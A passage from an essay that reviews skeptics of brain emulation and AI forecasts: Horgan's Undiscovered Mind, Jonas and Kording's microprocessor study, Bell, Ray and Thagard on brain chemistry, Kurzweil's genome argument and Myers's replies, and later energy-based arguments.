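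Horgan had better evidence for his next point, that neuroscientists kept dividing the brain into smaller parts without learning how the parts work together. In 1958 Torsten Wiesel and David Hubel were recording from a neuron in a cat's visual cortex, with little success, when a slide jammed in their projector. As they pushed it back into place, the neuron began firing rapidly, and they eventually realized it was responding to the edge of the slide moving across the cat's field of view. They later found neurons that each respond to lines at one particular angle, and won a Nobel prize in 1981 for the work.

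Scientists divided memory into separate abilities in the same way. In the 1950s many still thought of it as one versatile ability. Karl Lashley had found that rats with brain damage could still run mazes, and inferred that the brain stores memories everywhere. He had overlooked that a rat unable to remember the sights of a maze can still find its way by smell or touch. Later experiments separated conscious from unconscious memory, short-term from long-term, and memory for skills from memory for events, each with its own brain regions. Brain scanners then sped up this subdivision. Rodolfo Llinás, a neuroscientist at New York University, told Horgan that psychiatrists who found a red spot on a scan and called it the site of bad thoughts were practising phrenology, the old pseudoscience of reading character from bumps on the skull.

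If separate regions handle colour, shape and movement, something has to combine this information when a person sees a bouncing red ball. Hubel wrote, "Where it's assembled, and how, we have no idea." Neuroscientists call this the binding problem. Horgan renamed it the Humpty Dumpty dilemma and applied it to every field that divides the mind into modules, including artificial intelligence. He wrote that researchers were very good at taking the brain to pieces but had no idea how to put it back together.

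Horgan also argued that more research was making matters worse. Gerald Fischbach, the head of neurobiology at Harvard, told him that researchers had once known of a single receptor for the neurotransmitter acetylcholine and now knew of at least ten, and at least fifteen for GABA. "We're not close to having a unified view of human mental life," Fischbach said. Horgan contrasted this with physics, where Newton had explained falling objects, tides and planetary orbits with one force, and with molecular biology, where researchers had found that all organisms pass on their traits through essentially the same DNA-based method. Neuroscientists kept finding more complexity and no such common element, which Horgan called "anti-progress".

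Horgan found support in Wiesel, by then one of the most eminent people in neuroscience. The Society for Neuroscience had lobbied for the Decade of the Brain, but Wiesel told Horgan that the idea was foolish. "We need at least a century, maybe even a millennium," he said. He added that scientists still did not understand how the tiny worm *C. elegans* works, though biologists had studied it intensively.

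Horgan's last obstacle was that brains differ. A British boy named Alex was born with a badly malformed left hemisphere, the side that normally controls speech, and had not spoken by the age of eight, when surgeons removed that hemisphere to stop his epileptic seizures. Ten months later he began to talk, and by sixteen he was fluent. Cases like this make it hard to generalize about which part of the brain does what, so they count against a simple theory. They matter less for brain emulation, which would copy one particular brain, including its peculiarities.

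### Explaining, treating and replicating

The American edition has the subtitle *How the Human Brain Defies Replication, Medication, and Explanation*. In an article of the same name for *Psychological Science*, Horgan wrote that there had been little progress on any of the three, especially compared with what enthusiasts had promised. The British edition was called *How the Brain Defies Explanation*, a better choice because the claims about replication and medication need separate arguments. Doctors can treat a disorder that nobody can explain, and engineers may be able to reproduce an ability without an explanation of it.

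Horgan noted in passing that nobody had an accepted explanation of how lithium affects manic depression, though psychiatrists prescribed it because it helped. He based his case against Prozac on clinical trials, not on ignorance of the brain. As he read them, Prozac did no better than older antidepressants such as imipramine, and those did no better than talking to a therapist. By his interview with Mars Hill Audio (2000), he thought that practical advances in treating mental illness were possible even though a unified theory of the mind probably wasn't.

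Horgan's case against replicating the mind relied on the record of artificial intelligence. The psychiatrist Lehrman, in *Review of John Horgan's "The Undiscovered Mind"*, summarizes the chapter as saying that computers had succeeded at chess but that attempts to match the general intelligence of an animal or a child had failed. Horgan attributed this failure partly to researchers' neglect of emotion, which he considered crucial to human thought. Joseph LeDoux, a neuroscientist at New York University who called minds without emotions "souls on ice", similarly complained that cognitive scientists had studied reasoning and left out fear and desire.

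This was a reasonable description of AI in 1999, but it did not show that machines needed a theory of the mind, and engineers have since built systems that converse, write software and prove theorems without one. Horgan himself described some neuroscience that AI researchers had already used. Eric Kandel of Columbia University studied the sea snail *Aplysia*, which pulls back when something touches it. After repeated harmless touches, the snail's sensory neurons released less neurotransmitter and it reacted less. After electric shocks, they released more and it reacted to the slightest touch. These experiments supported the psychologist Donald Hebb's proposal that learning changes the strength of connections between neurons. Artificial neural networks are based on the same idea, as Horgan noted, and their designers did not need a full account of how the brain's parts work together.

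Of the four predictions people were making around 2000, only reverse engineering the brain clearly requires an explanation of how the brain works. Brain emulation certainly requires detailed knowledge of the brain's parts, but critics and enthusiasts disagreed about whether it also requires knowing what the parts do together.

Horgan distinguishes replicating the mind from explaining it, except when he is summing up. In the final chapter of the book, reprinted in a journal of psychedelic research as *The Future of Mind-Science* (Horgan, 2001), he granted that scientists may one day build machines that equal or surpass people in intelligence, but he disagreed with optimists who thought this inevitable. In the Flux interview *Science was always threatened by human limits* (2026), he recalled that he had ended *The End of Science* by imagining superintelligent machines, which Moravec and others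 were also thinking about. He supposed that the more intelligent such a machine became, the more its own existence would baffle it. In that story, engineers have replicated and surpassed the mind, but it remains unexplained.

### From slow progress to permanent failure

Even for explanation alone, a poor record up to 1999 is an uncertain guide to what came after. Horgan worded his forecast cautiously, writing that "there may be no unifying insight that transforms chaos into order", but the book is persuasive only to the extent that the reader finds this likely.

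Horgan had already criticized people who argued that science would keep advancing because it had advanced so quickly for a century. He called this a deeply flawed inductive argument, since rapid progress might be a passing result of unusual historical conditions. The same caution applies to predicting future failure from past failure. By his own figures, the Society for Neuroscience grew from 500 members at its founding in 1970 to more than 25,000 in 1998, so a large share of the research he was judging was less than thirty years old. Like Kurzweil, who extrapolated from rapid progress, Horgan extrapolated from a lack of progress without giving much explanation of why the trend would continue.

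Horgan thought neuroscience would be harder to unify than other sciences that had overcome similar confusion. In the 1950s physicists were discovering new particles almost daily and had no idea how to organize them, until Murray Gell-Mann sorted them by shared properties and later proposed that many were made of quarks. Several of the scientists Horgan interviewed, including Kandel and the psychologist Howard Gardner, expected some future genius to do the same for the mind, a belief he called the myth of the scientific savior. He thought that particle physics was a ten-piece jigsaw puzzle compared with neuroscience, and that anyone attempting a unified theory of the mind would have to cope with an astronomical number of findings, many of them contradictory.

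This is a good argument against expecting a theory as compact as Newton's, but it doesn't rule out something between such a theory and chaos. LeDoux also admitted to having no grand theory and said that neuroscience "hasn't had" its Darwin or Einstein, but he suggested that what people needed most might be "lots of little theories". One of his own concerned rats that learn to fear a tone because a shock follows it. The sound signal travels to the amygdala, a small structure deep in the brain, which triggers freezing. When he and his colleagues damaged one part of the amygdala, the lateral nucleus, the rats no longer learned to freeze at the tone, though their other abilities were intact. This explains a piece of behaviour without explaining the mind. A few hundred explanations like this would be very useful to someone trying to reverse engineer the brain, even if no one ever unified them.

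Horgan compared the study of the mind with fusion power and cancer research, two other efforts that had disappointed their supporters. The fusion comparison has held up better. Physicists had understood the basic principles of fusion since the 1930s but had not built an economical reactor. They still haven't, although in 2022 an American laboratory got more energy out of a fusion target than its lasers had delivered to it. Horgan considered cancer the closer analogy, and wrote in 1997 that overall death rates had stayed roughly flat since President Nixon declared war on the disease in 1971. Those flat rates were a poor basis for predicting the next few decades. Although nobody found a cure, the American cancer death rate fell by about a third between its peak in 1991 and 2022, because fewer people smoked, doctors found tumours earlier and treatments improved.

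His pessimism about consciousness has held up much better. He told Flux that in the early 1990s the biologist Francis Crick and his collaborator Christof Koch had half persuaded him that ordinary laboratory research would explain consciousness. The field seemed to be settling on a common approach. Since then, he said, there has been a "paradigm explosion", with competing theories based on quantum physics, psychedelic drugs, meditation and Buddhism. He now thinks his first book was not pessimistic enough.

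Other evidence supports Horgan on consciousness. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium, which included supporters of two leading theories of consciousness, published a test in Nature that both sides had helped design. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to how tightly a system's parts affect one another, and global workspace theory ties it to the broadcasting of information across the brain. The results contradicted important predictions of both theories. But this evidence concerns the gap Levine originally described, and none of the four predictions depends on closing it. Horgan's 2026 complaints about consciousness research are not much evidence about whether neuroscientists have got further with vision or memory.

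### What reviewers made of it

Many reviewers liked the book. Salon found Horgan's doubts convincing, but noted that he treated most fields lightly and that readers who wanted recent findings should look elsewhere. Kirkus Reviews (1999) called the book thought-provoking and useful. Lehrman, the most enthusiastic, thought Horgan had found that the emperor was naked, but then proposed his own theory that the key to human consciousness lies in moral and social rules.

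Finkbeiner, writing in The Wilson Quarterly, praised Horgan's prose and research but did not trust his conclusion. She wrote that he claimed to be balancing hope and scepticism, but that the book offered "plenty of grounds for skepticism and none for hope". She suspected that he had found limits to these sciences because he was looking for them.

The objection that Horgan quoted selectively has some merit, but it affects his forecast more than his account of the field. The admissions he collected came from people who had good reason to speak well of neuroscience. Fischbach had been president of the Society for Neuroscience. Kandel, a co-author of one of the field's standard textbooks, told Horgan that memory was far from solved and that researchers knew next to nothing about how different regions store and recall it. Selective quotation could exaggerate such pessimism but could hardly have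 invented it, so the book is good evidence about the state of neuroscience in the late 1990s. It is weaker evidence for Horgan's forecast, which the same people did not share. Kandel thought that sciences alternate between periods of splitting and periods of unification, and that his own was in a period of splitting. Goldman-Rakic allowed that nobody might ever explain what makes one person different from another, but she was sure that neuroscientists were on the way to understanding cognition. Even Wiesel, who spoke of a millennium, did not rule out eventual success.

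The harshest review came from Jacques Guy, a former AI researcher, in Times Higher Education. He attacked Horgan's argument that a century of research had failed to get rid of Freud, and that if psychoanalysis was worthless, its successors must be too. By that reasoning, Guy wrote, the survival of creationism would discredit Darwin. A theory can indeed be well supported while people still believe in its rivals, but creationists don't lead biology, and Horgan's list of Freud's admirers included Kandel, Gerald Edelman and Susan Greenfield, all prominent in brain research. That such people still find inspiration in a century-old theory with little experimental support suggests that nothing has clearly replaced it, though not that LeDoux's work on fear is as doubtful as the Oedipus complex.

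Guy was more modest about neuroscience than his tone suggested. He thought it was still a craft, like reverse engineering a computer without having seen its design. But he thought it absurd to say it could never become a science, since mathematics and statistics had also begun as crafts.

### A neuroscientist's tools on a known machine

Eighteen years after Horgan's book, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried out Guy's comparison on a computer chip. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* asked whether the standard methods of brain research would explain a machine that engineers already understand completely. If the methods worked, they should recover something like the account that students learn. In that account, the processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and then moves or combines numbers held in small stores called registers. An arithmetic unit does the adding,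 and it consists of simpler adders, which consist of logic gates, which consist of transistors.

Jonas and Kording chose the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I, which is almost identical to the one in the Atari game console of the late 1970s. Enthusiasts had already dissolved the casing in hot acid, photographed the chip under a microscope and traced how its 3,510 switching transistors connect, which gave them what brain researchers would call its complete connectome. They had used this to write a simulator that tracks every transistor and the voltage on every wire. Jonas and Kording ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall on the simulator and treated the games as the behaviour of an animal.

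They first tested the effects of damage, the method that produced much of the evidence in Horgan's book. They disabled each transistor in turn by jamming it on, then checked whether the machine could still draw the first picture of each game. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped every game from starting. Another 186 were each necessary for just one game. Each of these helps with some basic operation, such as adding, that only one game happened to need at that stage, so it would be a mistake to conclude that a transistor needed only for Donkey Kong was specific to that game.

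Next they treated each switch from off to on as a spike and looked for the kind of preference that Hubel and Wiesel had found in the cat. Some transistors switched much more often when the last dot drawn on the screen had a certain brightness, but none of the examples they displayed had a direct role in setting brightness. When they averaged activity over whole areas of the chip, as brain scans and electrodes do, they saw rhythms that differed from area to area and looked a lot like brain waves, but these rhythms were by-products of the computation.

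More elaborate statistics did somewhat better. One technique, Granger causality, tests whether past activity in one area helps predict later activity in another. It correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, which stores results, but in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. Another technique reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns. Some of these closely followed the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. Those signals are important, but one can know about them and still understand very little about how the chip processes information.

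The chip was much easier to study than a brain, because it has one type of transistor, behaves identically every time and lets the experimenter record everything at once. Jonas and Kording concluded that large amounts of data would not by themselves produce an understanding of the brain. Their study is a version of the Humpty Dumpty dilemma in which researchers can check the answer. It supports Horgan's complaint about the methods of his day, most of which were still in use.

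The comparison favours the pessimist in some ways. A microprocessor is general-purpose, so what a transistor contributes to a game depends on the program in memory. Many parts of the brain are more specialized, and Jonas and Kording accepted that damage and recordings are arguably more likely to reveal something there. They also had little control over what the chip was doing, because they only watched games start up. Hubel and Wiesel could show a cat one line at a time, and physiologists used similar means to work out what cells in the retina detect. Jonas and Kording acknowledged that the damage experiments would have been more informative if the processor had repeated a single operation, and that anybody who suspected the chip contained adders could have looked for them. Their test counts more against collecting data first and hoping that an explanation emerges than against starting with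 a good hypothesis.

It also undermines Horgan's forecast. The methods produced many accurate but disconnected findings about the chip, much like those he described for the brain, but the chip has an explanation simple enough to teach to undergraduates. One would therefore expect disconnected findings whether or not a unifying account exists.

The chip could still be replicated, even though the brain researchers' methods could not explain how it worked. The simulator ran the games correctly from a map of the wiring. But this way of copying the chip was slow, at about 1,000 clock cycles per second, while the processor in the Atari ran at more than a million. Programs that imitate the chip's instructions instead of its transistors play the same games at full speed on a cheap computer. The gap in computation between the two methods is like the one between Moravec's and Stevens's estimates for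 the retina.

The people who built the simulator needed to understand only the transistor. It has three terminals, and engineers know exactly how it responds to any input. Jonas and Kording point out that the human brain has hundreds of types of neurons and a comparable variety of proteins at each synapse. Nobody could yet specify what each of these parts does.

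## The argument from brain chemistry: Bell, Ray and Thagard

Anthony Bell, Thomas Ray and Paul Thagard argued that a model of the brain cannot ignore the chemistry of neurons. How a neuron responds depends on molecules inside it, molecules that diffuse from neighbouring cells, and hormones from glands elsewhere in the body. A model that consists only of neurons and their connections leaves these out. The enthusiasts who copied the 6502 processor, by contrast, could ignore almost everything about silicon, because a transistor in a circuit responds only to the voltages at its terminals.

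The three critics drew different conclusions from much the same biology. Bell decided that neurons are not a separate level of computing. Ray thought a silicon copy of a brain could not work, and Thagard thought the forecasters' counts were too low by many orders of magnitude. Kurzweil replied to Bell and Ray in the ninth chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). An admirer who signs as Alan reprints much of that chapter in *Responses to contrarianism in AI*.

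### Bell's argument from levels

Engineers design computers so that hardware details never affect the program. A circuit treats any voltage in one range as 0 and any voltage in another as 1, so small fluctuations in the flow of electrons do not change the result. A programmer can therefore predict what the machine will do from the bits alone. In his 1999 paper, Bell called such a machine dualistic and denied that the brain is, writing that "computer and program may be two, but mind and brain are one."

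Bell's evidence was that molecular processes keep changing how strongly a neuron reacts to incoming spikes, how readily it fires, which patterns of spikes it can produce and where new synapses form. Other influences act on many cells at once. Local electric fields affect whether neurons fire together, and nitric oxide, a gas that passes through cell membranes, adjusts the blood supply to active tissue. Bell thought that anyone who studied these mechanisms honestly would have to give up the neuron as a separate level of computing, though it remained a useful level of description.

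He argued that if molecules in every cell systematically and constantly use quantum events, then a cell is a different kind of thing from a logic gate. He did not claim that every molecule matters, and he thought it would be ludicrous to call a single quantum event necessary to how the brain works.

In *Biology*, the slides for a 2008 talk, Bell extended the idea to every scale. He proposed that calcium links the proteins inside a synapse the way voltage links the synapses of a neuron, and that spike timing does the same for small circuits and the phase of brain rhythms for larger ones. He treated these as one process seen at different resolutions, with no "cutoff level" below which a modeller can ignore the detail.

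Kurzweil answered that some electronic devices also combine the program with the machine. Manufacturers of consumer products sometimes build an image-processing algorithm permanently into a chip, but a programmable computer can still reproduce everything the chip does. He considered the usual separation of software from hardware an advantage because it lets people run the same program on a better machine later.

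This doesn't really answer Bell. The algorithm in such a chip is fixed, but the chip still works in bits, and its designers prevent stray currents from changing them. Bell argued that nothing in the brain keeps molecular events out of the calculation in this way. If he was right, a model that ignored the molecules would behave less and less like real neurons, and the modeller would have to include at least one more level of detail. That would make brain emulation harder and require far more measurement. It would be impossible only if the modeller had to keep adding finer levels forever.

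There are good reasons to think the descent ends somewhere. Molecules at body temperature jostle at random, and a synapse often releases no neurotransmitter when a spike arrives. Cells replace most of their proteins within days or weeks. A mild fever changes the speed of every chemical reaction in the brain. People keep their memories and skills through all of this, so the brain must tolerate a lot of molecular variation. Bell's slides give a partial answer, that "noise" is only a name for whatever an experimenter doesn't want to see. That is a fair warning about any one experiment, but it doesn't explain how a brain that relied on exact molecular detail could keep working through a fever.

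Bell's own research also shows that a model can achieve a lot without simulating molecules. In 1997 he and Terrence Sejnowski, another computational neuroscientist, ran a learning algorithm on small patches of natural images. It developed detectors much like the edge-sensitive cells that Hubel and Wiesel had found in the cat's visual cortex. Other researchers used related methods to reproduce more complicated visual cells and even their arrangement across the cortex. The approach became difficult when Bell and a colleague extended it to the exact timing of spikes. The slides call the resulting rule the most complicated of its kind that anyone had derived, and Bell attributed the difficulty to signals that travel backwards into a neuron's dendrites. So his objection is much stronger against emulating a brain than against reverse engineering a function such as edge detection.

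### A copy made of metal

Ray attacked the passage in which Kurzweil proposed copying a brain down to its neurotransmitters. He asked how anyone could copy a molecule of serotonin into silicon. Kurzweil had not made clear whether he meant software that simulated the molecules or physical neurons made of silicon, and Ray assumed he meant the second. Ray allowed that a copy in the original carbon chemistry might work, if someone could start it in the right state of activity and give it a body. But he argued that a metal copy of the same shapes would be an intricate moving sculpture that behaved nothing like a brain.

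Hardly anyone wanted to build that sculpture, and Ray also described a more sensible alternative, which was to learn what each part of the brain does and find something in the new material that does the same. He thought this would require a deep understanding of the brain and many devices that nobody had invented. Kurzweil had suggested that much of the work was avoidable, because a large part of a neuron's structure only keeps the cell alive rather than handling information.

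Ray aimed his chemical objection at this suggestion. The blood that keeps the brain alive also delivers hormones, which are signals. The membrane that holds a neuron together also conducts its spikes. He concluded that nobody could separate life support from information processing.

These examples prove less than Ray wanted. They show that one structure can have two jobs, but a modeller can represent one job and omit the other. Hodgkin and Huxley's equations for the membrane, for example, reproduce the spike without describing how the membrane keeps the cell's contents in. A modeller could likewise include the level of a hormone in the blood and leave out the red blood cells.

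Kurzweil replied that researchers describe a chemical process in equations, then either run the equations on a computer or build a circuit that follows them. He called the delivery of hormones "an extremely low-bandwidth phenomenon", meaning it carries little information per second. A hormone's level in the blood changes a setting that affects many synapses at once.

A rough calculation supports him. Suppose the brain responds to 100 hormones, and a model records the level of each once a second to three digits, which takes about ten bits. The whole brain would then need 1,000 bits per second, less than a telephone call carries. But a hormone's effect on a given neuron depends on which receptors the neuron has, how many, and what they do inside the cell. Kurzweil wrote that all these features "can readily be modeled", which is true only after they have been measured. The difficulty in modeling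 hormones is therefore mostly a lack of knowledge rather than computing power.

Ray also asked readers to imagine that they were robots who had never encountered carbon-based life, and that one of them proposed building a computer from a flask of methane, ammonia, hydrogen and water. The robot engineers might think of molecular switches, but never of neurons, which are gigantic compared with the molecules in the flask. Ray thought people were equally unimaginative about digital machines, and that copying the brain was the least imaginative way to make one intelligent.

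Kurzweil said this was his own point, since the purpose of reverse engineering was to understand how neurons handle information, not to copy their digestion. Ray had also tried to rule out reverse engineering, arguing that methods suited to living tissue would not suit a computer. That claim was too strong even then, because Hubel and Wiesel's discoveries about the visual cortex had already inspired the design of image-recognition networks that run on ordinary chips.

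### Signals beyond the synapse

Thagard covered much more of the chemistry. He pointed out that neural networks had captured features of thought that rule-based models in cognitive science missed, and that networks with realistic spikes had captured still more. He expected models that included chemistry to add to this, but did not want them to replace the others. He compared models to maps. A world map is enough to show that Italy is south of Switzerland, but a hiker in the Alps needs a more detailed one.

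Chemistry affects how long signals last. A few synapses are purely electrical and pass charged atoms straight from one cell to the next in microseconds. Fast chemical synapses take a couple of milliseconds. At a slow one, the signal passes through a chain of reactions inside the receiving cell:

1. The receptor activates proteins that produce a second messenger, a small molecule such as cyclic AMP.
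2. The second messenger activates enzymes called kinases.
3. The kinases attach phosphate groups to other proteins, which can switch them on or off.
4. Those proteins alter the channels in the membrane or cause the cell to make new proteins, and the neuron becomes easier or harder to excite.

The whole chain takes seconds, and its effects can last much longer. It also amplifies the signal, because one enzyme can activate hundreds of molecules at the next step. If two steps each amplify the signal a hundredfold, one molecule at the start leads to ten thousand active molecules at the end.

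Some fast receptors respond to a combination of signals. The NMDA receptor, for example, opens its channel only if glutamate has bound to it and earlier signals have already changed the membrane's voltage. It therefore detects when two events happen together, which is enough for a simple kind of learning.

Chemistry also lets brain cells influence each other by routes that a wiring diagram of the synapses does not show. Nitric oxide spreads from the cell that makes it to neighbours that share no synapse with it. Thagard cites Christof Koch's conjecture that, because of this spread, learning may change groups of adjacent synapses rather than single ones. A receiving neuron can also send chemical signals back to the sender, and brain cells have receptors for the immune system's messenger proteins.

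Some of the best evidence for Thagard's view comes from research on lobsters, which his paper does not discuss. About thirty neurons control the movements of a lobster's stomach, and in the 1980s physiologists bathed them in different neuromodulators. Dopamine, serotonin and octopamine could each restart a rhythm that had stopped, but the rhythms differed in speed, strength and which cells took part. In isolated neurons, dopamine silenced one type that serotonin did not affect, while both made another type fire faster and stronger bursts. The wiring was the same throughout, so the researchers could not have predicted from a map of the connections which rhythm the circuit would produce.

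The lobster is also good evidence for Kurzweil's reply. The neuromodulators worked by changing properties of each cell, such as how excitable it was. Someone who had measured those changes could represent them by changing settings in the same equations, with almost no extra computing.

Substances that diffuse through the tissue take more computation to model, because the model has to follow them from place to place. Dividing the brain's 1,500 cubic centimetres into cubes a hundredth of a millimetre across gives 1.5 × 10¹² cubes. Updating the amount of nitric oxide in each cube 200 times a second, at ten operations an update, takes 3 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, about a seventh of Kurzweil's estimate for the whole brain. Modelling several substances this finely would double his figure, but not multiply it by a million.

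Thagard argued that brain chemistry matters to thinking because chemicals affect emotions and emotions affect thought. He relied on this indirect argument because, as he admitted, there was little direct evidence linking the highest kinds of problem solving to particular neurotransmitters. People in a good mood categorize things more flexibly, and one theory attributes this to extra dopamine. The neurologist Antonio Damasio had studied patients with damage to the links between the cortex and the brain's emotional centres. They kept their verbal and mathematical abilities but made very poor decisions.

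This is persuasive evidence that a model of a particular person would need the chemistry of emotion. Thagard then applied this evidence to machines. Moravec and Kurzweil hoped that programs would evolve by trial and error, but a person has to give such programs a measure of success. He wrote that emotions provide that measure in humans and may be too complex for anyone to program. But the patients' difficulty was in ranking outcomes by how much they mattered, and a program can do that by giving each outcome a number. Deep Blue ranked chess positions this way. Thagard gave no reason why the ranking has to be chemical.

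### Thagard's count of proteins

Thagard also used brain chemistry to estimate the brain's computing speed. He multiplied a billion protein molecules per cell by 100 billion neurons and gave the product as 10¹⁷. He then supposed that a neuron that releases hormones, or stimulates a gland to release them, might influence a million others. He wrote that if every protein counts as a small processor, the brain performs about 10²³ calculations per second.

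The first multiplication is wrong. A billion (10⁹) times 100 billion (10¹¹) is 10²⁰, so his assumptions lead to 10²⁶ rather than 10²³. He also put Kurzweil's 2 × 10¹⁶ on the order of 10¹⁵, which is too low by a factor of 20. His printed numbers make the brain 10⁸ times as powerful as Kurzweil thought, and correcting both errors raises the ratio to 5 × 10⁹.

The delay formula, in which each doubling of the estimate costs one doubling time of computer power, converts these ratios into years:

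| Calculations per second | Multiple of Kurzweil's estimate | Delay if power doubles yearly | Every 18 months | Every two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ (proteins only) | 5,000 | 12 years | 18 years | 25 years |
| 10²³ (as Thagard printed it) | 5 million | 22 years | 33 years | 45 years |
| 10²⁶ (Thagard's assumptions, multiplied correctly) | 5 billion | 32 years | 48 years | 64 years |

Thagard noticed something similar himself. He remarked that 10²³ was still less than Kurzweil expected of computers by 2060.

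A more serious problem than the arithmetic is that Thagard's figure contains no rate. Kurzweil multiplied connections by 200 calculations a second, but Thagard multiplied only proteins by target cells, which gives a number of pairs. That equals a number of calculations per second only if every protein affects each of its million targets exactly once a second. Some enzymes carry out thousands of reactions a second, while a hormone may take minutes to act, so no single rate would suit them all.

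Multiplying by the million targets is also a mistake. Few neurons release hormones, and the proteins inside a cell do not each send a separate message to a million others. The target cells respond to the concentration of the hormone around them, which a program can calculate once and use for all of them. Simulating hormones therefore adds to the total instead of multiplying it.

Thagard conceded that counting each protein as a processor might not be legitimate, and said he did not know how to estimate the number of targets. But he insisted that the brain has more computing elements than neurons, which is quite likely true.

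His own figures allow a more careful estimate. A typical cell contains about 10,000 kinds of protein. A model that tracked the amount of each kind in each neuron, rather than every molecule, would have 10¹⁵ quantities to update. Ten updates a second at ten operations each would take 10¹⁷ operations per second. That is five times Kurzweil's estimate and equal to Bostrom's upper one, and computers would take two to five years longer to reach it than to reach Kurzweil's. If the chemistry at each of a neuron's thousand or more synapses has to be modelled separately, the total returns to 10²⁰ or higher. Nobody knew how much of this detail was necessary.

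All these numbers apply to simulating the chemistry without knowing what it is for. They don't affect Moravec's estimate, which he based on the output of the retina.

### The brain's design and the genome

Kurzweil also answered all claims about the brain's complexity by arguing that its design has to fit in the genome. Human DNA has about three billion base pairs at two bits each, or roughly 800 million bytes in his rounding. Much of it is repetitive, and in his 2001 reply to Jaron Lanier, published by Edge, he estimated that only 23 million bytes were useful, less than the size of Microsoft Word. In 2005 he raised this estimate to between 30 and 100 million bytes. He estimated that describing the state of a mature brain would take thousands of trillions of bytes. In a passage quoted in Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick*, he called the brain "at least 100 million times simpler than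 it appears".

His explanation was that the genome contains rules for growth, which cells apply repeatedly with random variation. He compared it to the Mandelbrot set, an endlessly detailed picture that comes from repeating the formula Z = Z² + C. In the cerebellum, which holds more than half of the brain's neurons, a few genes describe a pattern of four cell types, and development repeats the pattern billions of times.

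The figure for the genome is about right, but not for the reason he gave. Compression programs shrink human DNA by only about a fifth, because the repeated sequences have mutated and no longer match exactly. But comparisons between species suggest that natural selection preserves roughly a tenth of the genome, or about 75 million bytes.

The argument got its most public test in August 2010, after Kurzweil spoke at the Singularity Summit. Reporters wrote that he expected engineers to reverse-engineer the brain by 2020 with about a million lines of code. He got that figure by taking the compressed genome as 50 million bytes, assigning half of it to the brain, and allowing 25 bytes per line. Sejnowski, Bell's former collaborator, reportedly agreed that a million lines might be enough.

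In the scathing *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, the biologist PZ Myers wrote that the design of the brain is not in the genome. The genome supplies molecular tools and the conditions for using them, and the brain takes shape as billions of cells interact. One of his examples was RHEB, a brain protein 184 amino acids long, which he said Kurzweil would reduce to 12 bytes. (That was unfair, since the sequence needs 138 bytes and has little repetition to remove.) RHEB helps activate one group of proteins and inhibit another. Biologists had learned this from experiments and could not have worked it out from the sequence.

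Kurzweil replied that he had said two decades, not one, and that he had never proposed to work out the brain from its genome. He said the genome only limited how much information the brain could contain before it interacted with its environment. Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, also rejected this argument. He wrote that nobody would count the transistors in an Intel processor and conclude that the number limits the complexity of all the software that runs on it.

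Information theory gives each of them part of the argument. Let K(x) be the length of the shortest program that produces x. Then

K(brain) ≤ K(genome) + K(everything else that shapes the brain) + a constant.

"Everything else" includes the egg cell, the laws of chemistry, the body, experience and chance. Interactions among cells, however intricate, add nothing to the right-hand side by themselves because they follow from what is already there, and Myers was wrong to imply otherwise. But information from outside does count. His processor is a good example, since its software comes from somewhere else.

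The amount that comes from outside therefore matters. *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010), a post on a neurology blog, objected that no brain exists before it interacts with its environment. The visual cortex needs visual stimulation to organize itself, depth vision needs both eyes, and the language areas need exposure to language. The objection identifies a serious flaw in Kurzweil's wording but does less damage to his project, because engineers can train a machine on pictures and speech too. He had already written in 2005 that an artificial intelligence would have to be a learning system rather than billions of lines of hand-written rules.

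Even with a sound limit on the complexity of the brain's design, Kurzweil could not have inferred much about when brain-equivalent computers would arrive. A short program can take an enormous time to run, and running the genome would require simulating the chemistry of a developing embryo. A short program can also be very hard to find. Someone who saw only a picture of the Mandelbrot set could not easily work out the formula. The genome is a compact recipe for a newborn brain, but it works through cell chemistry, and neuroscientists still have to find a recipe that works on a computer.

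The limit is irrelevant to brain emulation because Kurzweil's own figure for a mature brain is tens of millions of times larger than the genome. Myers illustrated this with the large branching neurons of the cortex. They all have the same general form, but no two branch alike, and nobody could emulate Kurzweil's brain with a billion identical modules.

Myers also complained that Kurzweil predicted exponential growth in knowledge of the brain without any measure of how much people already knew or needed to know. *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* developed this into a better argument. The last tenth of the genome was about as hard to read as the first, so faster machines finished sequencing it early. In other fields, each gain is harder than the one before, which can cancel the benefit of better tools. The blogger's example was speech recognition, which seemed to have stalled in 2010 but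 has improved enormously since.

Myers predicted that in 2020 nobody would be able to give a computer an unknown protein sequence and get back a complete description of its functions. He was right about the functions, but he had called predicting how a protein folds an essential first step, and at the end of 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods could determine them. It learned from structures that biologists had already worked out and didn't simulate the physics of folding. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to avoid modelling every mechanism, though the shape of RHEB still doesn't reveal everything it does in a neuron.

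### Simulation in principle and in practice

Kurzweil's most general reply was that a computer can simulate anything that mathematics can describe. The brain consists of matter and energy, which follow natural laws that mathematics can express, so in his view some algorithm can simulate human thought. He called this the strong form of the Church–Turing thesis.

*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) distinguishes two versions of the Church-Turing thesis. The original, mathematical version holds that a Turing machine, an idealized computer, can carry out any step-by-step calculation. The physical version holds that such a machine can simulate any physical system as accurately as one likes, given the laws of physics and the system's starting state. Kurzweil needs the physical version, which is much stronger and more controversial. It is a reasonable assumption, since nobody has found a process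 in the brain that violates it, but it sets no limit on the time or energy the simulation may take.

Recent defenders of the chemical objection have focused on energy. In a 2022 paper, Thagard argued that even if thought is computation, and so could in theory run on any material, running it on anything but neurons might take too much energy. Chirimuuta builds on this in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* (2026). Chirimuuta calls a system practically medium independent if people can feasibly take a formal description that accounts for what the system does and run it in a fundamentally different material. Chirimuuta thinks the brain fails this test because organisms had to save energy, so evolution exploited whatever the particular molecules in cells could do with little of it. An imitation in another material has to use energy to produce those effects some other way.

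Chirimuuta quotes a comparison in which a brain runs on about 17 watts and a large computing cluster on about two million, over 100,000 times as much. The comparison is loose, because such a cluster does not do the work of exactly one brain. But it is a better argument than Ray's, because it describes the difference between tissue and silicon in terms of energy use, which engineers can measure. *Life as Plasmas* (2026) goes too far in treating Thagard's energy argument as a refutation of the idea that the same computation can run on different materials, since needing far more energy does not make a computation impossible.

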